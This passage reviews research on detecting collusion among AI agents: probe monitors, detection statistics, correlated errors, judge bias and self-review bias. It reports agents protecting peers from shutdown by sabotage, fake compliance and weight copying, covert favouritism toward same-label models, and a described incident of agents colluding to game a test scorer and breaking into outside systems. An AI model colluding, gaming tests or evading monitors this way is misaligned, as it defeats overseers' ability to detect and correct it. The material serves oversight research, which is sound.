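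A shared monitor can pool the scores of several agents. Suppose scores count standard deviations above the honest average, and honest agents' scores vary independently along a bell curve. One honest agent in 44 scores above 2, so such a score is weak evidence against a single agent. Two particular honest agents both score above 2 only about once in 1,900 cases. (Copies of one model weaken this argument, because the same harmless feature of a task may raise both scores.)

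Pooling also helps a monitor that reads only text or actions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites an experiment in which Makins and colleagues divided an attack among several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

### AUROC and recall

Researchers usually report a monitor's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen colluding group a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

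An operator also has to set a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. If the operator accepts false alarms for 1% of honest groups, they set the threshold so that only 1% of honest groups score above it. Recall is the share of colluding groups that score above the same threshold.

A monitor can have a high AUROC but poor recall at a low false alarm rate. Suppose five of 100 honest groups score higher than every colluding group, and the other 95 score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.95. But to keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold must be high enough that at most one honest group exceeds it. Every colluding group scores below that threshold, so recall is zero.

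### NARCBench

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks for testing monitors that read activations. In its main part, CORE, four agents form a committee that chooses between two options. The 50 scenarios come from 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each scenario runs once with honest agents and once with two colluders, who are told to steer the vote and can plan over a private channel that the monitor can't read.

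Rose and colleagues trained the probe on 16 of the 17 fields and tested it on the other, repeating this for every field. They then applied probes trained on CORE to two unfamiliar sets of tasks, TRANSFER and STEGO. TRANSFER covers six other kinds of work, such as reviewing code and framing news stories. In STEGO, agents play blackjack, and one of them secretly passes information to another in ordinary-looking conversation.

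The probe gives each agent a score, and the monitor has to turn four scores into one verdict on the group. The simplest rule takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Some invented scores show how the two rules differ:

| Scores of the four agents | Highest score | Top two minus bottom two |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
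| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

If an unfamiliar task raises every honest agent's score to 3, only the first rule gives a false alarm. But the second rule would miss a coalition of all four agents. Rose and colleagues tested three further methods. One measures how similar the agents' activations are, and the other two train a second classifier, either on summaries of the scores or on the activations. They argue that no method is likely to be best in every case, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly their activations show it.

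The table gives the AUROC of the best method for each model.

| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CORE** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **TRANSFER** | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| **STEGO** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Claude models that read the STEGO transcripts could not tell collusive games from honest ones without examples. When given examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

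An operator would probably score somewhat lower than these figures, because it has to choose a method before it knows which works best. For GPT-OSS-20B on STEGO, the five methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Detection was also harder in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues doubled the group to eight agents running Qwen3-32B, the best AUROC on TRANSFER was 0.64 with two colluders and 0.74 with four.

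Recall on TRANSFER was much less impressive than AUROC. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method detected 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false alarm rate. That figure is rough because the set has only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.8%.

### Agents that refuse

In NARCBench, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had an instruction to collude, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction, even if it couldn't detect whether an agent acted on it. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this by adding agents that receive the instruction but refuse to follow it.

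Mohsin and Rahman's committees have three to eight members, all copies of Qwen3-14B, and anywhere from one member to all but one may have the instruction to collude. The evidence in each case supports one of two options, and the colluders try to get the other adopted. The agents discuss the case in public for four rounds and then vote. Mohsin and Rahman count an attempt as a success if every colluder votes for the unsupported option, which happened in 412 of 1,000 attempts.

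They compared these attempts with 1,900 other episodes. Some had only ordinary agents, while others resembled collusion, such as those where agents used a private channel for honest coordination or openly stated a preference for the unsupported option. In 300 episodes, the refusers received the colluders' instruction and private invitation word for word, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to take part.

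Mohsin and Rahman first trained a probe with the NARCBench method, on colluders and ordinary honest agents. The probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector by Xu and colleagues that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents coordinating honestly. It flagged 19% of agents with no special instruction.

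One remedy is to include refusers and other innocent agents in the training examples. A probe trained this way separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86% of attempts before any vote, with a 1% false alarm rate. But a refuser's prompt has one sentence that a colluder's lacks, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting the instruction without that sentence.

Mohsin and Rahman fed the same public messages through the model again, with the instruction and the private messages removed. Colluders and refusers now differed only in what they had written, and the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in three repetitions, to 0.75 on a code-review task, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the instruction. Part of the fall, however, may be because the probe had not been trained on agents' messages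 without the instructions that produced them.

Another comparison used the text unchanged. In some episodes, agents with the colluders' prompt neither made a private deal nor voted for the unsupported option. The probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted.

Colluders and ordinary agents differ in ways that have little to do with collusion. A classifier given only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.54.

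A monitor that can read the agents' prompts doesn't need a probe to detect the instruction, because it can read the instruction directly. The probe can still be useful if someone has planted the instruction where the monitor can't see it.

### Reading the result of the vote

A monitor can also score well by reading the outcome it is supposed to predict. Mohsin and Rahman wrote a rule that flags a group if any member votes for the unsupported option. The rule uses no model or activations, yet it detected successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990. By definition, every successful attempt contains such a vote, and honest committees seldom produce one.

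The rule catches nothing before the vote. Two language models that judged the public discussion scored an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench also scores its committees after the vote. Its collusive runs are limited to those in which both colluders coordinated and carried out the plan, so its results don't show how well a monitor catches failed attempts.

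The rule did worse on the code-review task, which resembles the earlier examples with a committee of reviewers. A board decides whether to merge a change that contains a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check, and the colluders try to get it approved. Honest boards also approve some flawed changes, so a vote to approve is weak evidence of collusion. The rule still had an AUROC of 0.98, but it caught only 15% of successful collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate.

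### What the public messages leave out

Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe caught far more attempts before the vote than any monitor that read the public messages. The text monitors could have missed evidence in the messages, or the messages could have contained too little of it. In 57% of the committee attempts and 52% of the code review attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the unsupported option before the vote.

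To estimate how much a reader could learn from the agents' stated positions, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority label from three people on 97% of a sample of 60 messages. They then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of collusion attempts in committees, and none of those in which the colluders did not reveal their preference. The strongest probe caught 77% of the attempts in which they did not reveal it.

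All four of Mohsin and Rahman's text monitors exceeded the 5% detection rate that they call an upper bound for readers of the public record. A classifier based on word counts caught 20% of attempts, and a small fine-tuned language model caught 18%. Two language models acting as judges, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B, caught 10% and 25%. The bound therefore applies to a monitor that considers only which option each agent supports. Wording and tone evidently help detect collusion, though not enough to match the probe.

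Silent attempts are also less dangerous than one would expect from their number. Only 19% of the successful attempts were silent, and about one silent attempt in seven succeeded. Text monitors face a similar problem when agents first look for partners. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) report that at a 5% false-alarm rate, most monitor set-ups caught fewer than half of the pairs that had found each other in a public channel.

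### Finding the decision itself

An operator wants to know which agents decide to collude, regardless of their instructions. Mohsin and Rahman therefore gave agents the colluders' instruction but told them that joining the coalition was their choice. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. They all had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate joiners from refusers could not rely on the instruction.

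This decision probe distinguished colluders from the earlier group of refusers with an AUROC of 0.93. With the instruction removed, its AUROC was still 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the strongest earlier probe. The activations therefore contain some information about what an agent has decided.

The probe's signal is too weak for reliable alarms. When trained only on free choices, the probe caught 19% of committee attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding several kinds of honest agents to its training raised this to 45%, the best result for a probe of this type. Adding more examples of agents choosing to join a coalition did not help. The probe's worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly in private, which suggests that it partly detects agreement with a partner.

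In another test, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned copies of the model on colluders' replies, so that the goal of colluding came from the weights and not from an instruction. In a pilot, these copies voted for the unsupported option 96% of the time, even though their prompts were honest. Copies fine-tuned on honest coordinators' replies never voted for it.

The strongest of the earlier probes separated the two kinds of copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.93. Readers of the public messages reached 0.76 and 0.81. The probe's separation held (0.991) for messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the unsupported option. Of these tests, this one is the closest to collusion that comes from training.

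Choosing a threshold for raising an alarm was harder. With the threshold from the committee experiments, the strongest probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of groups with honestly fine-tuned copies and 28% of groups with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms, but it caught only 14% of the groups with the goal. The test covered only ten scenarios, and Mohsin and Rahman also acknowledge that the probes may have detected traces of the colluders' style that fine-tuning left in the weights.

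Some evidence suggests that the model uses the pattern the strongest probe detects. Erasing that pattern from colluders' activations reduced the success rate of collusion attempts from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random pattern had no such effect. But adding the probe's pattern to refusers' activations did not make them collude, so the pattern alone doesn't produce the decision to collude.

Probes have done worse when agents collude without being instructed or trained to. Both teams tested their probes on the game by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which agents accept work they haven't been able to verify. Rose and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, depending on how they combined the scores. Mohsin and Rahman got 0.50, while a classifier that counted words in the agents' messages reached 0.89.

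The two teams disagree about how openly agents collude in this game. Rose and colleagues ran new episodes, searched the agents' explanations of their verdicts, and found explicit talk of collusion in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Mohsin and Rahman, who used the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, say that the agents discuss collusion openly.

### How large the penalty must be

These recall figures can take the place of p, the probability of detection, in the deterrence condition pF > (1 − p)g. The penalty F must then be more than (1 − p)/p times the gain g. For the committee task, before the vote and at 1% false alarms, this gives:

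| Monitor | Recall | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of stated positions | 0.05 | 19 times the gain |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 0.25 | 3 times the gain |
| Best decision probe | 0.45 | 1.2 times the gain |
| Strongest probe, which mostly detects the instruction | 0.86 | 0.16 times the gain |

The last row is misleading, because the condition assumes that agents that comply are never punished. Let q be the chance that an agent is punished even though it complies. Deviating is then worth (1 − p)g − pF and complying is worth −qF, so the penalty deters the agent only if

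(p − q)F > (1 − p)g.

For the decision probe, q = 0.01 only raises the penalty needed from 1.22 to 1.25 times the gain. q matters much more for a detector like AcMAS, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. If the operator ignored the refusers, a penalty of 0.14 times the gain would seem sufficient. But an agent that has already received the instruction is almost as likely to be flagged if it refuses as if it colludes, so deterring it takes a penalty of 4 times the gain, and no penalty would work if p and q were equal.

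The condition also assumes that the monitor identifies every member of the coalition. With the strongest probe's scores, Mohsin and Rahman could name the members almost without error. Their method considers every possible coalition C and calculates

(average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|),

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside it. The coalition with the highest value is the suspect. For five agents with scores of 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0, the value is 3.3 for the three high scorers and 2.2 for any two of them, so the method names all three without knowing k in advance. But since this probe mostly detects the instruction, the method may simply be naming the agents that received it.

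### When collusion is rare

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if most groups are honest. Suppose one task in a thousand involves collusion, and the monitor performs as well as the decision probe, with a recall of 0.45 at a 1% false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 tasks, the monitor catches 45 of the 100 collusive ones and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 honest ones. Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms, or about 4%, are correct.

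An operator that punished every group the monitor flagged would therefore mostly punish honest agents. Alarms are more useful for deciding what to audit. If an audit always reveals the truth, the operator finds 45 cases of collusion with 1,044 audits, whereas it would need about 45,000 random audits to find as many.

A stricter threshold makes each alarm more reliable but misses more collusion. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the decision probe's recall was 0.24. In the same 100,000 tasks, it would catch 24 cases of collusion and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in five would be correct.

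The false-alarm rate can also change when the type of work changes. Mohsin and Rahman set the strongest probe's threshold to give 1% false alarms on committee votes, then applied it to code review, where the rate was 2.5%. When they set the threshold on code review and applied it to committee votes, the rate rose to 4%. An operator can correct this by resetting the threshold on honest examples of the new work, without needing examples of collusion.

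If the same agents work together repeatedly, the monitor can also accumulate evidence across tasks. Rose and colleagues describe a method for this but leave large-scale testing to later work. The monitor keeps a running number that starts at 1. After each task, it multiplies the number by a factor that is high when the evidence points to collusion and that averages at most 1 for honest agents, whatever happened on earlier tasks. The chance that an honest group ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitor watches. If each collusive task contributes a factor of 3, the number first passes 100 on the fifth task, at 243. The guarantee fails if the operator has misjudged how honest agents behave.

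### Agents that know about the monitor

To deter agents, an operator has to let them know that it is watching, and this may make them harder to catch. Mohsin and Rahman told their agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal state. With the threshold unchanged, the strongest probe's recall fell from 0.87 to 0.71, and to 0.55 when the colluders were also instructed to avoid detection. False alarms also dropped almost to zero, because the warning lowered the probe's scores for all agents. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall, so an operator that announces a monitor should calibrate it on agents that have been told about it. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents trained to defeat the probe, which might evade it better.

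These agents were told to collude, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning discourages collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested the effect of a warning in a market where two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Both agents ran a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to maximise profit. The competitive price was $1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was $1.93. On the paper's scale, a profit gain of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

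| What the prompt said about monitoring | Average price | Profit gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Both will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |

Warning agents about their behaviour may have reduced collusion somewhat, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Prices stayed above the competitive level in every case. The warning named no penalty, so an agent that weighed only profit had no reason to change its prices.

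Actual fines did little better. When another copy of the model acted as a warden and imposed them, the profit gain was 0.39 ± 0.22. Without fines, the agents earned $27.36 per round, compared with $22.30 under competition, so about 18% of their profit came from collusion. The fines were generally a few percent of profit, which left most of that gain intact. Penalties reduced collusion substantially in the Cournot markets of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, where the lowest fine was normally 35% of a firm's profit for the round.

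The same paper gives a reason to doubt monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. By altering the model's activations, the researchers moved its pricing from almost competitive (a profit gain of 0.01) to strongly collusive (0.78), yet a language model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. Tests with seven judge models also found no statistically significant link between the reasoning and the size of the alteration. Reasoning may be more informative when nobody has tampered with the model, since the alteration may itself have separated what the agents wrote from what they did. A monitor that knew the firms' costs and the demand for their products could have detected the change from prices alone.

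## Experiments on agents and monitors built from the same model

The warden in that pricing experiment ran the same model as the two sellers it fined. It may have set small fines because it shared the sellers' blind spots, favoured agents like itself, or was simply bad at choosing fines. A monitor from another model family could help with blind spots or favouritism, but it would not necessarily set better fines. Other experiments test more directly what copies of a model share.

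### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so an operator can't tell from their overall agreement whether they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

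| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 71 | 349 |
| **Questions** | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| **Same wrong answer, if models guess** | 33% | 13% |
| **Same wrong answer, measured** | 60% | 42% |

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, two models that both answer correctly will be marked as making the same error. Models could therefore agree more than chance predicts even if they shared no training. The cause matters little to an operator, because a bug that every model classifies as harmless will get past all of them.

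Using models from different developers helps only partly. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Sharing a developer added 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 8, so a pair sharing both would agree about 54% of the time. Both rates are far above the 13% expected from guessing.

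On Helm, how often two models agreed depended more on their accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. Two models from the same developer agreed only 2 points more often than two from different developers, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two of average accuracy.

A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model either. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. An operator that estimates how many independent agents it has by counting developers could therefore be badly wrong.

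### Measuring similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also uses the questions models get right. It takes the rate at which two models agree and corrects for the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

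Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions. Both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and they pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, which adds 3%. Their expected agreement is therefore 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Independent models score 0, models that always agree score 1, and models that agree less often than expected score below 0.

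The measure's name is CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. "Probabilistic" refers to how it calculates observed agreement on a question, which is

Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o),

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over all the options. If one model leans 51 to 49 towards an option and the other leans 49 to 51, the sum is about 0.5, so CAPA doesn't treat a near tie as complete disagreement. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which an older measure called error consistency does not.

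Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found the same for more accurate models. Both papers date from the first half of 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. If the trend has continued, current models make even more similar mistakes, but neither paper has data on them.

### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one language model to mark the answers of another. Goel and colleagues tested whether such judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy separately, on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

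The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3.1-70B did better on the multiple-choice version, answering 51% correctly compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The correlation between the marks a model received and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve good marks and also resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. It was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B and generally higher for smaller judges. Judges also favored similar models from outside their own family.

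Similar errors are enough to produce this preference, and so to make a monitor lenient, even if the judge has no loyalty to the model and doesn't know whose answers it is marking. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Suppose a judge is also wrong on half of the questions that a model gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, as on Helm, the judge approves 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the model's wrong answers. If they agreed in only a third of those cases, it would approve 17%.

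### Monitors that review their own work

A developer can save money by asking an agent to check its own code in the same conversation where it wrote the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the agent's judgement. They had models write patches for software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked.

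When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, where nothing suggested that it had written them, its ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch in the reply after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The AUROC fell mainly because GPT-5 overrated patches that failed.

The bias also affected security reviews. In one test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that led models to write unsafe patches. A model that had just written such a patch was up to five times as likely to approve it as a model that saw the patch in a fresh context. Letting a model reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

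Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect. The average risk rating for a patch typically varied by no more than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the model had actually written the patch just before rating it. Khullar and colleagues compare this to a person's reluctance to criticise a decision they have already made.

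The monitor approves bad work by an agent that runs the same model, which can look like collusion even though the two are not coordinating and the monitor is not responding to a label. Khullar and colleagues conclude that such failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming. An operator that finds a monitor approving bad code from its own model should therefore try the monitor in a fresh context before assuming that the monitor and agent are working together. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were short.

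### Games against oneself

Copies of a model could also cooperate because each reasons that the others will choose as it does. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether a model becomes more cooperative when it believes its partner is itself.

In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally. A player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, but if both contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10. A player that expected its partner to match its choice would therefore do best to contribute everything.

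Long and Teplica told each model that it was playing either another AI agent or itself. In their first two studies, GPT-4o always faced Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick faced Qwen3 235B, so no model really played itself. Some prompts also told the player to prioritise the common good or its own payoff. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told that it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same priority.

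| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common good, original prompts** | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| **Own payoff, original prompts** | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| **Common good, reworded prompts** | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| **Own payoff, reworded prompts** | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

With the original prompts, cooperation rose when the players pursued their own payoff, as evidential reasoning would predict. But it fell when they were supposed to pursue the common good, which evidential reasoning doesn't explain. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have been wary of an opponent with the same abilities as theirs, though the models seldom mentioned playing themselves when they explained their choices.

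The wording of the prompts may also have made the models suspicious. The original prompts repeated the rules and the partner's identity every round, and in one game Claude Sonnet 4 complained that it had received its seventh reminder. For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons. Most of the effect disappeared, so it can't have come from a settled view about how to play against a copy.

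In a third study, four instances of one model played together, so the agents were copies whether or not they were told so. When pursuing the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it was told it was playing itself, the reverse of the original result. Given the same description, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when pursuing its own payoff, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

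Only the description of the partner changed, so all of these differences are responses to the prompt. Long and Teplica's studies don't show whether real copies cooperate more than a mixed group when nobody tells them what they are, because the games with copies had four players and the mixed games had two. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) summarises newer experiments by Kundu and colleagues, in which models were more likely to cooperate with a partner described as highly similar. The direction of this effect was more consistent than in Long and Teplica's studies, but it was also a response to how the partner was described.

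### Protecting another agent

The agents in these games could gain from cooperating. A monitor might also protect an agent without gaining anything itself.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in tasks where another AI faced shutdown. The prompt described the model's past dealings with the other AI but never asked the model to protect it, yet all eight did in some cases. They deliberately made errors, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply when they expected to be watched, and tried to copy the other AI's weights elsewhere. Cassel and colleagues, who date the study to 2026, add that models inflated the other AI's evaluations, which is what operators fear a monitor will do.

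Models protected cooperative partners most, at rates of up to 99%. According to Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, a Russian news report on the study, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of an ally almost every time, but did so in about 15% of cases when it didn't regard the other AI as a partner. This supports the proposal to rotate monitors, because a monitor that has never worked with an agent may be less likely to protect it.

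The other AI doesn't have to promise or do anything in return for the protection, so the protection doesn't show that the two coordinated. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggest that the cause is a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps something like solidarity among AIs. They compared friendly partners with unfriendly ones, so it remains unclear whether a model protects its own copies more than other models.

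Cassel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested whether an agent treats another agent differently depending on which model the other runs. They placed five models in seven kinds of workplace and measured how often each helped or comforted another agent. In one workplace, an agent's jobs filled a shared computing queue, and the agent could give up places so that a newcomer could work. The researchers varied the newcomer's model and told the first agent that model's name.

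Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own families better than other models, while Grok 4.3 treated models from its own family worse. Averaged over the seven settings, the gap was at most 13 percentage points.

To separate the name from the model behind it, Cassel and colleagues switched the labels in a procurement task in which Claude Opus 4.8 could give resources to another agent:

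| Model that the other agent ran | Label that Claude saw | How often Claude gave resources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | 15% |

When the researchers varied the label and the model independently, only the label had a clear effect. Claude Opus 4.8 was therefore responding to a name in the prompt, and it gave real copies of itself no special treatment when they were labeled with another name. Khullar and colleagues found that labels hardly mattered, but their models were older and were rating code, whereas Claude was deciding whom to help. An operator would have to test the effect of labels for each kind of decision.

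A reader of Claude's explanations would not have detected the favouritism. Claude usually said that giving resources to an agent labelled Claude was efficient, and that it refused agents with other labels because it had to focus on its own task. Yet it rated the abilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about equally. *Value Leakage* (2026) calls such a bias covert if a user who takes the model's statements at face value would think the answer unbiased. The paper detects this bias by comparing answers to prompts that differ in one detail. An operator can do the same by changing only the name of the agent that a monitor reviews.

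There is less evidence that this favouritism affects monitoring. In the test closest to monitoring, a model watched one agent abuse another in a conversation and could step in. Claude seemed to favour its own family there too, but the difference disappeared when Cassel and colleagues repeated the test. Giving up a place in a queue is also very different from hiding another agent's sabotage, and Cassel and colleagues say that their work doesn't establish how far such favouritism leads to collusion.

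### Whether a monitor from another family does better

In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99. GPT-5 scored lower when it rated the patches in the conversation where it wrote them, but at least as high in a fresh context. On this task, the operator would have gained as much by starting a new conversation as by switching to another model family. But Claude's score and GPT-5's fresh-context score were both close to the maximum, so a difference between the families would have been hard to see. The researchers also had not instructed the models to slip bad patches past a monitor.

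Switching to a monitor from a different model family can also reduce its ability if the operator has to use a weaker model. In Goel and colleagues' study, more capable judges gave scores that depended more on the accuracy of the answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves because they mark down correct answers that they mistake for wrong ones. A weak monitor would therefore reject more good work and miss more bad work. None of these studies measures whether the benefit of a monitor that makes different errors from the agent outweighs the loss of ability.

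Some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 of 100 bugs and misses 20:

| Second reader | Finds, of all 100 bugs | Finds, of the 20 that the reviewer missed | Bugs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the reviewer | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| A weaker model with unrelated errors | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| A weaker model with similar errors | 60 | 4 | 16 |

The weaker model is the better choice if its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, but slightly worse if they are similar. Its overall score is 60 in both cases, so the operator can't use the score to determine which case applies. To find out, the operator has to test each candidate on the bugs that the reviewer has already missed.

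Agents built from different models may still collude. In Cahyono's experiment, collusion usually returned even when a newcomer ran a different model from its partner. A monitor is better able to notice an agent's bad work when the two make unrelated errors, but that doesn't give it a reason to report the work.

### Copies and mixed coalitions under a mediator

None of these experiments compares a coalition of copies of one model with a coalition of different models under the same mediator. The three-player game in *CoopEval*, where players can delegate to a mediator, would suit this comparison. A researcher could let two of the players plan together, and vary separately whether they run the same model and whether their prompts identify them as the same model.

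If pairs of copies withdrew from the mediator more often whatever they were told about each other's model, the cause would be something they share, and the operator would need a more varied group of agents. If only what they were told mattered, the operator could reduce the risk by not telling agents which model the others run, as long as they couldn't recognise one another by their writing.

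## Collusion observed outside experiments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face after hundreds of them had found a way to work together. OpenAI had not told them to collude, or even that they could communicate. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, researchers often prompt the agents with orders to form a coalition.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt analysed the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's invitation and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

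### How the agents found each other

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from several models and meant each to work in isolation. But the agents shared an internal store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other there.

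The first message on the main board came late on 8 July, from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

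The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore started large joint projects to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, and about 700 agents took part, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

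This was collusion because the agents jointly broke the rules of the test to get a passing score. Unlike the agents in the theorems, many of them also had a reason to cheat alone. An agent with an impossible task fails if it follows the rules, so it gains from any cheating that might succeed, even alone. Following the rules was therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and a guarantee that protects an equilibrium against coalitions would not have applied.

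### A coalition with a coordinator

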